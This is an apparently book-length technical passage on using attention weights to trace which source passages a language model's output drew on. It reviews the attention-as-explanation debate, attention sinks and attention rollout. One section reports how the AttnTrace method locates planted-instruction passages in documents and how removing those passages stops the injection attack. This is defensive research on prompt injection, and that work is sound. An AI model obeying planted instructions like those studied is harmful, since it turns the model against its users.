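With one-second units, second 1 ranks first by a wide margin, but with four-second units, seconds 5 to 8 rank first. Averaging would not change either ranking, since the units in each have equal lengths.

Yan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting the same recordings into two-second units and again into four-second units. They compared the selections by dividing the time both covered by the time at least one covered, so identical selections score 1.

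| Input | Two-second units | Four-second units |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Audio | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Random selections would score 0.15. If two selections are equally long, an overlap of 0.50 means they share two-thirds of their seconds. So the longer units select much the same parts of the recording, but a third or more of the selected time can change even when the model, its output and its attention weights stay the same. Some of this is unavoidable, because a four-second unit cannot include one high-scoring second without its neighbours. Yan and colleagues recommend fixing the unit length and reporting it.

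Boundaries that follow the content may help more than equal intervals. For summaries of recorded meetings, the first version of OmniTrace used speech-recognition software to divide the audio into coherent stretches of speech. The sources it identified for Qwen2.5-Omni had an F1 of 83.1, measured second by second against labels from another AI model. The score dropped severely when the method used raw audio tokens instead. MiniCPM-o's score also dropped without the segments, but it was only 33.5 with them, so good boundaries did not make up for other differences between the models.

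Unit length also affects how a test's results look. Wang and colleagues divided the text in three ways and repeated their planted-instruction test on each, with three copies of the instruction per document and five selected units. Precision is the share of selected units that contained planted text, and recall is the share of units with planted text that the method selected.

| Unit | Precision | Recall | Attack success after removal |
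|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.91 | 0.69 | 3% |
| Passage of 100 words | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1% |
| Paragraph | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1% |

Precision is highest for sentences and recall is highest for paragraphs, but most of the difference comes from how many units contained planted text. A precision of 0.91 means that about 4.6 of the five selected sentences contained planted text. If the recall was 69%, there were between six and seven such sentences, so a method that selects only five could not have found them all. By the same calculation, about three paragraphs contained planted text, so at least two of the five selected had to be false alarms. Removing the selected units stopped the attack almost every time, whichever division the researchers used. Precision and recall are therefore comparable between two papers only if the text is divided in the same way in both.

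### Averaging only the strongest tokens

Averaging over a whole passage dilutes the important attention if it falls on only a few tokens. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues' AttnTrace first averages each source token's attention over all heads, layers and output tokens, then averages only the K highest values in each passage. If a passage has fewer than K tokens, it averages all of them.

K moves the rule gradually from the maximum to the mean. For the three spans at the start of this section, the scores are:

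| K | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the maximum) | 0.10 | 0.025 | **0.14** |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.025 | **0.0725** |
| 3 | **0.05** | 0.025 | **0.05** |
| 5 | **0.05** | 0.025 | 0.032 |

C ranks first while its one strong token dominates the average, but A ranks first once C's weaker tokens also count. B never ranks first because it has no strong token.

Wang and colleagues tested different values of K on documents with planted instructions. Values between 5 and 10 worked best, and performance declined gradually at higher values. The advantage over averaging the whole passage was largest when AttnTrace ran on small random selections of the passages. With five planted copies and selections of 10% of the passages, K = 5 improved precision by 10% and recall by 7% compared with K = 100, which the researchers treat as equivalent to direct averaging.

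The full AttnTrace method improved on direct averaging by more than this. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, it found 95% of the planted passages, compared with 75% for direct averaging. But AttnTrace also runs the model on 30 random selections of the passages, so this difference overstates the effect of the choice of K alone.

Top-K averaging reduces the dilution of long spans, but length still affects the score. A passage of 200 tokens has more chances to contain five high weights than a passage of 20. Most of the AttnTrace experiments avoid this problem by using passages of similar length, so they offer little evidence on how the rule would rank a short caption against a long paragraph.

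### Combining the strongest source tokens of each output token

AttnTrace discards weak weights after it has averaged over the output. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, discard them earlier, separately for each output token. Their aim is to find the evidence for a short phrase inside an answer, such as "one million dollars". They use the attention weights of one layer near the middle of the model, averaged over its heads, and proceed as follows:

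1. For each output token, find the two prompt tokens with the most attention, counting both the documents and the question.
2. Discard any of these that belong to the question.
3. Take the union of the remaining source tokens over the whole phrase, adding up the weights of tokens that several output tokens selected.
4. Remove any source token that has no other selected token within two positions, since isolated tokens are often punctuation.
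5. Add up the remaining weights in each passage, and name the passage with the highest total.

For attention weights, this amounts to a sum that sets all but the two largest weights in each row to zero, so a long passage can no longer get the highest score by collecting many small weights. If both of an output token's strongest prompt tokens are in the question, the output token contributes nothing in step 2, whereas in ClinTrace every output token has to vote for a source, even if the sources received very little of its attention.

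Short phrases can also be hard to attribute. Suppose the answer says that a company earned one million dollars in 2012 and two million in 2013. When the model produces "one", it has not yet written "million dollars" or "2012", so its attention may not distinguish between the two years. Ding and colleagues use a dependency parser, which identifies the grammatical relations in a sentence, to find other words in the same statement. For "one", these include "company", "earned" and "2012" but not "two million" or "2013". They then add the source tokens of these words to the union.

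They tested the method on two datasets in which people had marked the passage or sentence that supports each phrase. They also compared the union with averaging, but used hidden states (the vectors the model computes at each position) for this comparison instead of attention weights. The table gives the percentage of phrases for which each method, run on Qwen2-7B, identified the right source.

| Method | QuoteSum | VERI-GRAN | QuoteSum, with parser | VERI-GRAN, with parser |
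|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged | 80.4 | 67.1 | 79.3 | 62.8 |
| Hidden states, union | 80.0 | 73.1 | 89.4 | 81.9 |
| Attention, union | 79.4 | 70.9 | 93.3 | 84.6 |

Without the parser, the union had no advantage on QuoteSum and a modest one on VERI-GRAN. With the parser, it was 10 to 19 points better than averaging. Additional words help the union because each one adds its own source tokens, whereas an average over more words becomes less specific. The experiments did not include averaged attention weights, so they do not show whether the union would also beat the simpler rules from the start of this section. Both datasets consist mainly of phrases copied word for word from the documents, the easiest case for a method that looks for a few strongly attended tokens.

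Adding the parser improved both agreement with human labels and the choice of passages that influenced the model's output. Ding and colleagues removed the passage each method chose and measured how far the log-probability of the phrase fell. On QuoteSum, with Qwen2-7B both writing and tracing the answers, the average drop was 4.08 for the attention union alone and 6.17 with the parser. It was 5.85 for averaged hidden states, 0.81 for a random passage, and 6.41 for the passage with the largest possible drop. The attention union alone agreed with the human labels about as often as averaged hidden states did, but was clearly worse at finding the passage that the model depended on.

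For a whole output sentence the parser adds nothing, since the sentence already contains all its own words. The union may also be too broad, because 25 output tokens can select up to 50 source tokens, which may lie in several passages. When Ding and colleagues cited every passage with a score above zero, they found more of the needed sources than a system that selects its evidence before writing, but they also added unnecessary ones. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, recall rose from 69% to 82%, while precision fell from 69% to 65%. Requiring each passage to reach a minimum share of the total, as ClinTrace does with its votes, would probably remove some of the unnecessary citations but also lower recall somewhat.

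## What did the debate over attention as explanation establish?

The idea that attention shows where a text came from began in machine translation. Older statistical systems built each output phrase from one phrase of the source. Researchers call such links between corresponding words a word alignment, which the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes as an explanation of the translation.

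*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention to a neural translator and plotted the attention weights as a "soft" alignment. When the model translated "European Economic Area" into French, it attended to "Area" when producing "zone", then moved back one word at a time to produce "économique européenne".

Even these first plots showed more than alignment. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", the model has to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'", which depends on the next word. It therefore attended to both "the" and "man" while writing "l'". A word-for-word alignment would link "l'" only to "the", even though "man" influenced the choice. Attention can differ from an alignment and still identify text that the model used.

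### Early signs of trouble

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) checked whether the source word with the highest attention weight for each output word was also the one chosen by fast-align, a standard alignment program. The two agreed for 72.5% to 78.0% of words in five translation directions, but for only 14.9% from German to English. In a German example they plotted, all the weights seemed to be off by one position, although the system translated well.

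Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive reason for the shift, but the models' design makes it possible. The models used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a running summary. One network reads forwards and another backwards, so the vector at each position can contain information about the whole sentence. If the vector at one position describes the previous word, the model can retrieve that word by attending to the position after it.

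Attention could also concentrate on punctuation. Kiyono, Takase and colleagues (2017), in *Source-side Prediction for Neural Headline Generation*, trained a recurrent model on 3.8 million pairs of news sentences and headlines. They recorded its attention weights for a sentence about Tokyo stocks closing higher and the headline "tokyo stocks end higher". For both "tokyo" and "end", the highest weight fell on the sentence's full stop. The vector at the full stop probably summarised much of the sentence, so the model could have used the word "tokyo" from the sentence without giving much weight to that word's position.

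Transformers had the same problem. *On The Alignment Problem In Multi-Head Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes a user who wants to replace "strong" with "powerful" as the translation of a Chinese word. The software looks for the source word with the highest accumulated attention, but the highest value is at the end of the sentence, so the software cannot make the replacement.

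### Jain and Wallace's tests

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the words a model attends to most are responsible for its output. Their main models used a bidirectional LSTM, a type of recurrent network, followed by one attention layer, and made predictions from that layer's weighted sum of the LSTM's output vectors. The tasks included judging film reviews, detecting diabetes in hospital notes, answering questions about news articles, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

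"Attention is not Explanation" starts from the premise that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance. The paper compares the ranking of words by attention with rankings by the gradient of the output with respect to each word and by the change in the output after removing the word. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means that two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order.

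The table gives averages for some of the datasets, and a range where the result differed between classes. The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

| Dataset | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and removal | Simpler model: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
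| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Attention agreed only weakly with the other measures in the LSTM, but much more closely in the simpler model. Jain and Wallace suspected that this was because the LSTM mixes information from many words into each position before attention is applied. Each weight then applies to a mixture of words, even though a heatmap displays it over a single word.

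One weakness of τ is that it counts every pair of words equally, even though a long review contains many irrelevant words whose order is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but replied that noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and removal, which was generally much higher. They left open whether attention agrees better on the few most important words. Agreement on those words matters more for source attribution than agreement on the full ranking, since a reader usually sees only the top one or two spans.

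They also changed the weights directly. First, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. The clearest exception was hospital notes that the model had classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They often found weights that barely overlapped with the originals. In one negative film review, the model had attended mainly to "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01.

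### Do other weights with the same output refute the actual ones?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients and removal but rejected the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from altering the attention weights. A trained model computes these weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights directly, separately for each text, without showing that any single trained model would produce all the replacements.

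It is also easy to find other attention weights that give the same prediction. In a classifier with two classes and a linear output layer, each position contributes a number, and the score is the attention-weighted sum of these numbers. An IMDb review has 179 tokens on average. If its weights must sum to 1 and give the same score, there are 177 independent directions in which they can change, as long as no weight becomes negative.

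Suppose three positions contribute the following numbers, where negative means evidence of a bad review:

| Position | Evidence | Actual weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| waste | −6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| time | −2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| was | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | −4 | −4 |

Both sets of weights give a 1.8% probability of a positive review. But the weights still affect the prediction, because putting all the weight on "time" would raise the probability to 12%. Finding a second set of weights that gives the same prediction therefore does not show that the actual weights explain nothing.

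Now suppose the LSTM has spread the sentiment information over the whole text, so that all three positions contribute −4. Every set of weights then gives the same score, so the actual weights don't explain why the model scored the film negatively. A search for alternative weights succeeds in both cases, but shuffling the weights can change the score to −3 or −5 in the first case and has no effect in the second. Jain and Wallace's shuffling results are therefore stronger evidence than their more striking examples of alternative weights.

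### What happens when the top weights are removed?

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the narrower question of whether a high weight marks a vector that matters to the rest of the model. They trained classifiers with five or ten possible labels on reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon and on questions from Yahoo Answers. Some models applied attention to all the words at once, and others applied it first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They set selected weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and recomputed the prediction.

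Removing the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were almost equal. This supports attention as an explanation, but the effects were often tiny, even when the top weight was 0.4 larger than the random one. In the sentence-based models with recurrent encoders, neither removal changed the predicted label for 84% to 90% of the test documents, even though attention in these models usually covered ten or fewer sentences.

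Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights one after another, in different orders, until the predicted label changed. A good ranking of the weights should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer than a random order, but ranking by gradients needed fewer still. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the documents. In all 16, it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

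The amount of mixing made a large difference here too. Among models that applied attention to all the words at once, those with a recurrent encoder often kept their label until most of the attention weights were removed. Models in which each position had information only about its close neighbours changed their label sooner, and models without an encoder changed it sooner still. In models without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better.

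Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. Some later summaries make the result sound worse for attention. For example, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) report in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that higher weights did not have a larger effect, which contradicts Serrano and Smith's comparison with random weights.

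### Does the model need attention at all?

If a model does not need attention for a task, changing its attention weights should make little difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested for this need by training the same LSTM with equal attention weights on every position. On two news datasets, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They excluded these datasets from their later tests, arguing that attention cannot be expected to explain a prediction that does not require it.

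They also trained eight copies of the LSTM from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary without any attempt to change them. For short film-review sentences (SST), the copies attended to mostly the same words. For hospital notes of patients without diabetes, the weights varied considerably, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for these notes were less surprising.

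Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights contain useful information about words. They gave the LSTM's weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context, and compared the results with those from equal weights and from weights the simple model learned itself. The table shows F1 for each version.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, own weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights |
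|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 |

The LSTM's attention weights helped the simple model on every dataset, so they are not arbitrary. But this doesn't show that the LSTM relied on the highly weighted words, since highlights made by a person who had never seen the LSTM might have helped the simple model too. On IMDb, the weights raised the simple model's F1 from 0.863 to 0.905, while removing them lowered the LSTM's F1 by only 0.023.

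Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that developers can train a model to make almost the same predictions with very different, and potentially misleading, attention weights.

### Why the answer depends on the task

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that the negative results came mainly from tasks in which attention matters little. They compared single-text classification with tasks that involve two texts, such as question answering, and with translation. The table shows the change in the models' scores. The first four rows are in percentage points of accuracy, and translation is in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation.

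| Task | Score with learned weights | Change after shuffling the weights | Change after training with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST film reviews | 83.4 | −1.7 | −1.0 |
| IMDb film reviews | 90.7 | −5.1 | −0.8 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.0 | −41.8 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 63.4 | −54.8 | −30.8 |
| English–German image captions | 31.3 | −29.7 | −10.4 |

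Shuffling the attention weights hardly affected the film-review classifiers but severely degraded the models for the other tasks. Vashishth and colleagues attribute this difference to how the weights are computed. In their single-text classifiers, a position's weight depends only on its own vector and on learned parameters, so the attention layer acts as a gate that scales each vector. In tasks with two texts, the weights also depend on the second text, such as the question, and in translation they depend on what the model has written so far.

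The argument that attention acts as a gate does not by itself show that the weights are uninformative, because a gate that blocked every word except "waste" would explain a great deal about the prediction. The stronger evidence is that the classifiers worked almost as well when trained without that gate.

The large drops on two-text tasks also need careful reading. In the basic SNLI model, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's vectors, and the second sentence affects the result only through the weights. When the weights are equal, the second sentence has no effect, and accuracy falls to 34%, about what guessing among three answers would give. This shows that the model needs attention, but not that the most attended word is the evidence for its answer.

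The CNN questions show that a model can depend heavily on its attention weights even if they rank most words differently from other measures. Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling the weights eliminated most of the accuracy, yet Jain and Wallace had measured a τ of only 0.20 between attention and gradients. Attention was more reliable at the top of the ranking. On the two-text and translation tasks, removing the position with the highest weight changed the output substantially more than removing a random one.

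### What counts as an explanation?

Part of the disagreement was about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted explanations to be faithful, but Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that other researchers accept explanations that are only plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a plausible explanation need not be unique and that people should judge its quality. Jain and Wallace had not included such a human evaluation.

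Vashishth and colleagues asked people to judge whether the three words with the highest attention weights were relevant to the prediction. For each of two tasks, the raters saw 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights.

| | IMDb reviews | bAbI questions about short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights looked relevant | 84% | 98.5% |
| Prediction correct with original weights | 91% | 98% |
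| Prediction correct with shuffled weights | 84% | 24% |

The attention weights on IMDb looked plausible, but the model could usually reach the right answer without them. A heatmap would have convinced most readers on both tasks, although only the bAbI model depended strongly on its attention weights. Readers' approval of a heatmap therefore cannot replace testing whether the model depends on those weights.

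For source attribution, Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that an explanation need not be unique. If two passages give the price of a museum's new wing, a model may use either or both, and an attribution that names only one can be correct. Jain and Wallace also considered this possibility, but thought a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter still caution, based on their results, against expecting attention to provide "one true, faithful interpretation".

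### What carries over to present language models

Most of these experiments used recurrent classifiers with a single set of attention weights per text. A current language model may have more than 1,000 attention heads, and it generates text instead of choosing one of a few labels. Jain and Wallace left generation for future work. Serrano and Smith warned that their test of changed labels might be too coarse for generation, since almost any removal could change the choice among thousands of possible words. The removal test avoids this problem by using the fall in log-probability, which also measures smaller effects.

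The finding that models can ignore their attention weights probably applies least to transformers. Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the weights of BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions, and of a translation transformer. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including classifying single texts. Transformers rely on attention to move information between positions, so unlike the LSTM classifiers, they cannot work without it. But the drop in performance from shuffling whole layers is weak evidence about whether the highest weight identifies the right sentence.

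The concern about mixing applies much better to transformers, because their layers mix information between positions. A weight in a later layer may therefore apply to a vector that already contains information from other words.

Jain and Wallace found different attention weights that gave the same output. Pooling adds a difficulty that the 2019 debate did not cover, because different outputs can also have the same span scores. Suppose one head gives 0.8 of its attention to sentence A and 0.2 to sentence B, and another does the reverse. The average is 0.5 for each sentence. If the heads swapped their weights, the averages would stay the same, but the output could change because the two heads copy different information.

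### From explanation to prediction

Later papers did not settle the original question, which Sun and colleagues still called debatable in 2021. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024), Naim and Asher argue that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are incorrect, and propose a way to isolate the part of the weights that affects the output.

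According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should defend attention when measures designed to show importance already exist. The main answer now is that obtaining attention weights takes much less computation than calculating gradients or repeatedly removing parts of the input, so even an imperfect signal can be useful if its errors are known.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues accordingly recast the debate in 2025 as a question of whether attention can predict the effect of removing part of the input. They hide random sets of spans and record the probability of the same output each time. They then check whether this probability tends to be higher when the remaining spans have a higher total score. Suppose the attention scores of four sentences are 0.30, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.15. If the scores are predictive, hiding the third sentence should lower the probability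 more than hiding the first two together.

This test does not require the weights to be unique or convincing to a reader. It is also stricter in one respect than Serrano and Smith's removals, which erased a vector after the encoder had already spread its information to other positions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hide the span's tokens in every layer and head, so the model cannot recover the hidden text from the vectors of neighbouring tokens.

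*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) similarly treats attention patterns as correlations that can suggest hypotheses, with removal experiments needed to establish a cause. The 2026 OmniTrace experiments likewise evaluate attention by the lift of the spans it selects.

In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the plain average of attention over heads predicted removal effects much less well for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, than for Llama-3.1-8B. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini wrote that a football player scored field goals from 27, 21 and 25 yards. Average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token in the match report, while a method based on 256 removals gave high scores to words related to the statement.

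## What does an attention weight fail to record?

An attention weight determines how much of a value vector a head copies. It doesn't record how large that vector is, where its content came from, or what the rest of the network does with it. Some of this information can be recovered with little extra computation from other numbers in the same run of the model, but the rest can't be recovered from attention alone.

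### The size of what a head copies

A long value vector changes a head's output more than a short one with the same weight. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.7 to a value vector of length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to one of length 1.5. The first adds a vector of length 0.07 to the output, and the second adds one of length 0.30, which is more than four times as long despite having less than a third of the weight.

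Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the product:

contribution of a position = ‖α f(x)‖ = α × ‖f(x)‖

Here α is the attention weight, f(x) is the value vector after the head's output matrix projects it to the dimension of the residual stream, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector.

They tested the measure on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that the separator markers in BERT's input received very high attention weights, yet changing these weights hardly affected its predictions. The weights had little effect because separators with higher weights tended to have shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, a pattern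 absent from the weights.

For ordinary tokens, the correction is usually modest. Within one head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths averaged 22% of their mean. Most of the benefit comes from discounting markers, punctuation and very common words.

Kobayashi and colleagues also compared the two measures on word alignment in German-to-English translation. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with the products, compared with 28.4% for the alignment program fast-align. Averaged over all layers, the error rate was 68.5% with weights and 60.4% with the products. Including vector length lowered the error rate, but the choice of layer affected it far more.

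A vector's length doesn't capture its direction, so adding lengths across heads can overstate a position's contribution. If one head copies the vector (1, 0) from a position and another copies (−0.8, 0), the lengths add up to 1.8, but the sum of the vectors has length 0.2. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this problem within a layer by adding the heads' vectors first and then measuring the length of the sum. Their measure still describes a position's contribution to only one layer's output, which later layers may or may not use.

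### Attention sinks

The separator token in BERT is an attention sink, a position that receives much attention but contributes little content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink by this mismatch rather than by high weight alone, because a position with a high weight may also be important.

In current language models, the usual sink is the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that it received almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B. For the much smaller GPT-2, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measures an average weight of 0.56 in layers 4 to 11 of 12. Translation models can have a sink at the end of the text instead. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in NLLB-200,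 the marker at the end of the source sentence receives about 83% of the attention from the translation to the source, while content words receive about 12%.

Sinks exist because a head's attention weights must sum to 1. Even when a head has nothing useful to copy, the weight has to go somewhere, and it disrupts the output least on a token with a short value vector. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this from the fact that a head's output can be no longer than the weighted average of the lengths of its value vectors. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a vector of length 0.1 and the rest to vectors of length 1, its output has a length of at most 0.19.

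Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the first token, which has the shortest value vector. They argue that such attention sinks help deep models by slowing the mixing of information between positions. When they removed the start marker from Gemma's input, changing one word altered the vectors at other positions much more than it did with the marker present.

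Sink vectors are short but not zero. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured them in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The median sink vector was 5% to 30% of the typical length and tended to point slightly away from the other value vectors.

The word at the sink position has little effect on how much attention the position receives. Ran-Milo and colleagues deleted the content of GPT-2's first token, leaving only its position information, and the average weight stayed at 0.56. When they instead gave it the second token's position information, the weight fell to 0.02. They also point out that other architectures lack parts of the mechanism they found in GPT-2 but still have sinks, so a correction designed for one model may not work for another.

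For attribution, a sink is harmless as long as it lies outside the candidate spans. A fixed instruction before the document keeps the first token out of every span, but this may not be enough because the document can contain its own sinks. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) found that in Mistral-7B, the start marker and the first line break in a text both had residual stream vectors hundreds of times as long as the median token's. Later line breaks had vectors of ordinary length. A sentence containing the first line break could therefore attract attention unrelated to its content.

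Removing the sink and rescaling each head's remaining weights to sum to 1 can make matters worse. Suppose two heads attend to spans A and B as follows:

| | Sink | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.215 | **0.255** |
| Average after rescaling each head | | **0.60** | 0.40 |

Head 1 is nearly idle, but rescaling makes it count as much as head 2, which reverses the result. The original weights already count idle heads less, so it is safer to drop the sink without rescaling.

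Oskin's measurements also explain why span scores are so small. He examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on stretches of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Sinks, defined broadly to include line breaks and the first 64 positions, received 60% of the attention. Of the remainder, about half went to the current token and the 64 before it, and 18% went to content words further back. That 18% is about 7% of all attention, and in a long document it is divided among many sentences. The shares of 1.5% to 3.5% for winning sentences in ClinTrace therefore don't indicate a malfunction.

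Punctuation inside a span is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that models gather the information of a sentence at its full stop, which would make a high weight there informative. The short vectors in BERT suggest that a high weight on punctuation may also be a way for the model to copy almost nothing. Measuring the vector lengths in the model being studied would help distinguish these cases.

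### Similar texts split the attention

Softmax divides a fixed total of attention among positions, so a token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. Suppose a head attends to eleven tokens and computes a score of 4 for each relevant token and 0 for each of the others. If only one token is relevant, it gets e^4 / (e^4 + 10) = 54.6 / 64.6 = 0.85 of the attention.

| Relevant tokens | Weight on each | Total weight on relevant tokens | Weight on each other token |
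|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.004 |

If five passages report the same price, each may get less than a quarter of the attention that one passage would have received alone, even though the head's total attention to the price is higher.

The relevant tokens still rank first within this head, but the ranking can change once the method averages over heads. Suppose a second head gives 0.25 of its attention to a full stop in an unrelated passage and none to the relevant tokens. If there is one relevant token, it averages 0.42 and the full stop averages 0.13. If there are five, each averages 0.10, and the full stop ranks first because its average is still 0.13.

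Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the largest weight that any of m relevant tokens can receive:

largest weight ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1) × e^(−s)), where s = ‖q‖ × √(2mλ/d)

Here ‖q‖ is the length of the query, d is the number of entries in each key, and λ is the variance of the relevant tokens' keys in the direction where they vary most. If those keys are identical, λ and s are zero and the bound is 1/m. That gives 0.50 for two tokens and 0.20 for five, very close to the weights in the table.

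The bound is much weaker for keys that differ. With five tokens and s = 2, it is 0.65. Because s contains m, the bound rises back towards 1 as m grows if λ stays the same. It therefore explains why attention splits among near-copies, but not why it splits among passages that support the same answer in different words. It also applies only to the weight on a single token, while a span score may combine the weights of many tokens.

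Wang and colleagues confirmed the effect on questions from HotpotQA. They varied the number of planted passages that led to the same answer, and removed other passages to keep the total constant. As the number of planted passages rose, the largest weight on any token in them, averaged over questions and layers, fell steadily.

AttnTrace counters this with its random subsets of the passages, in which similar passages compete less often. With B = 30 subsets, each containing a share ρ = 0.4 of the passages, it computes

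score of passage C = 1/B × the sum of C's scores in the subsets that contain it

where the score within a subset is its average over the most attended tokens. Suppose 50 passages include five that say the same thing. A subset contains 20 passages, and one that includes a given relevant passage will include on average 1.6 of the other four. If the keys are nearly identical, that passage now gets roughly a third to a half of the attention, compared with a fifth when all five are present.

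The formula adds some noise because it divides every passage's total by B, even though each passage appears in only about 12 of the 30 subsets. A passage that happens to be drawn 15 times gets a score 25% higher than an equally relevant one drawn 12 times. Dividing by the number of subsets that contain the passage would remove this difference.

When Wang and colleagues increased ρ, which sets the size of the subsets, accuracy rose, levelled off, and then fell as the subsets approached the full set. With subsampling, the score measures how much attention a passage gets when some of the other passages are missing, which may differ from how the model divided its attention when it wrote the answer. If the aim is only to handle exact duplicates, it is simpler to treat them as one span and add up their attention.

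### Content that has moved between positions

Mixing between positions can lead pooled attention to the wrong sentence. Take two sentences from an invented article:

- A: "The new wing cost 40 million euros."
- B: "That sum was far above the budget."

Suppose a two-layer model is about to write the token "40". In layer 1, "sum" attends to "40" with weight 0.8 and to itself with weight 0.2, which copies the figure into sentence B. The output position and "40" each attend only to themselves in this layer. In layer 2, the output position attends to "sum" with weight 0.9 and to "40" with weight 0.1.

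The pooled attention, averaged over the two layers, is 0.45 for "sum" and 0.05 for "40". The method therefore attributes the figure to sentence B, although it came from sentence A.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer and adding the residual connection, which carries each position's own vector forward:

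A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

W is the table of attention weights in a layer, and I is the identity matrix, with 1 for each position's link to itself and 0 elsewhere. **Attention rollout** multiplies these tables from the last layer down to the first:

rollout = A(L) × A(L − 1) × … × A(1)

This calculation multiplies the weights along each path from the output position to an input token, then adds the products. For "40", the direct path contributes 0.05 and the path through "sum" contributes 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18, so the total is 0.23. For "sum", the total is 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27.

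**Attention flow** treats the same weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from the output position to each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For "40", the two paths carry 0.05 and 0.40, and for "sum" the only path carries 0.45.

| Method | "40" in A | "sum" in B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled attention | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Rollout | 0.23 | 0.27 |
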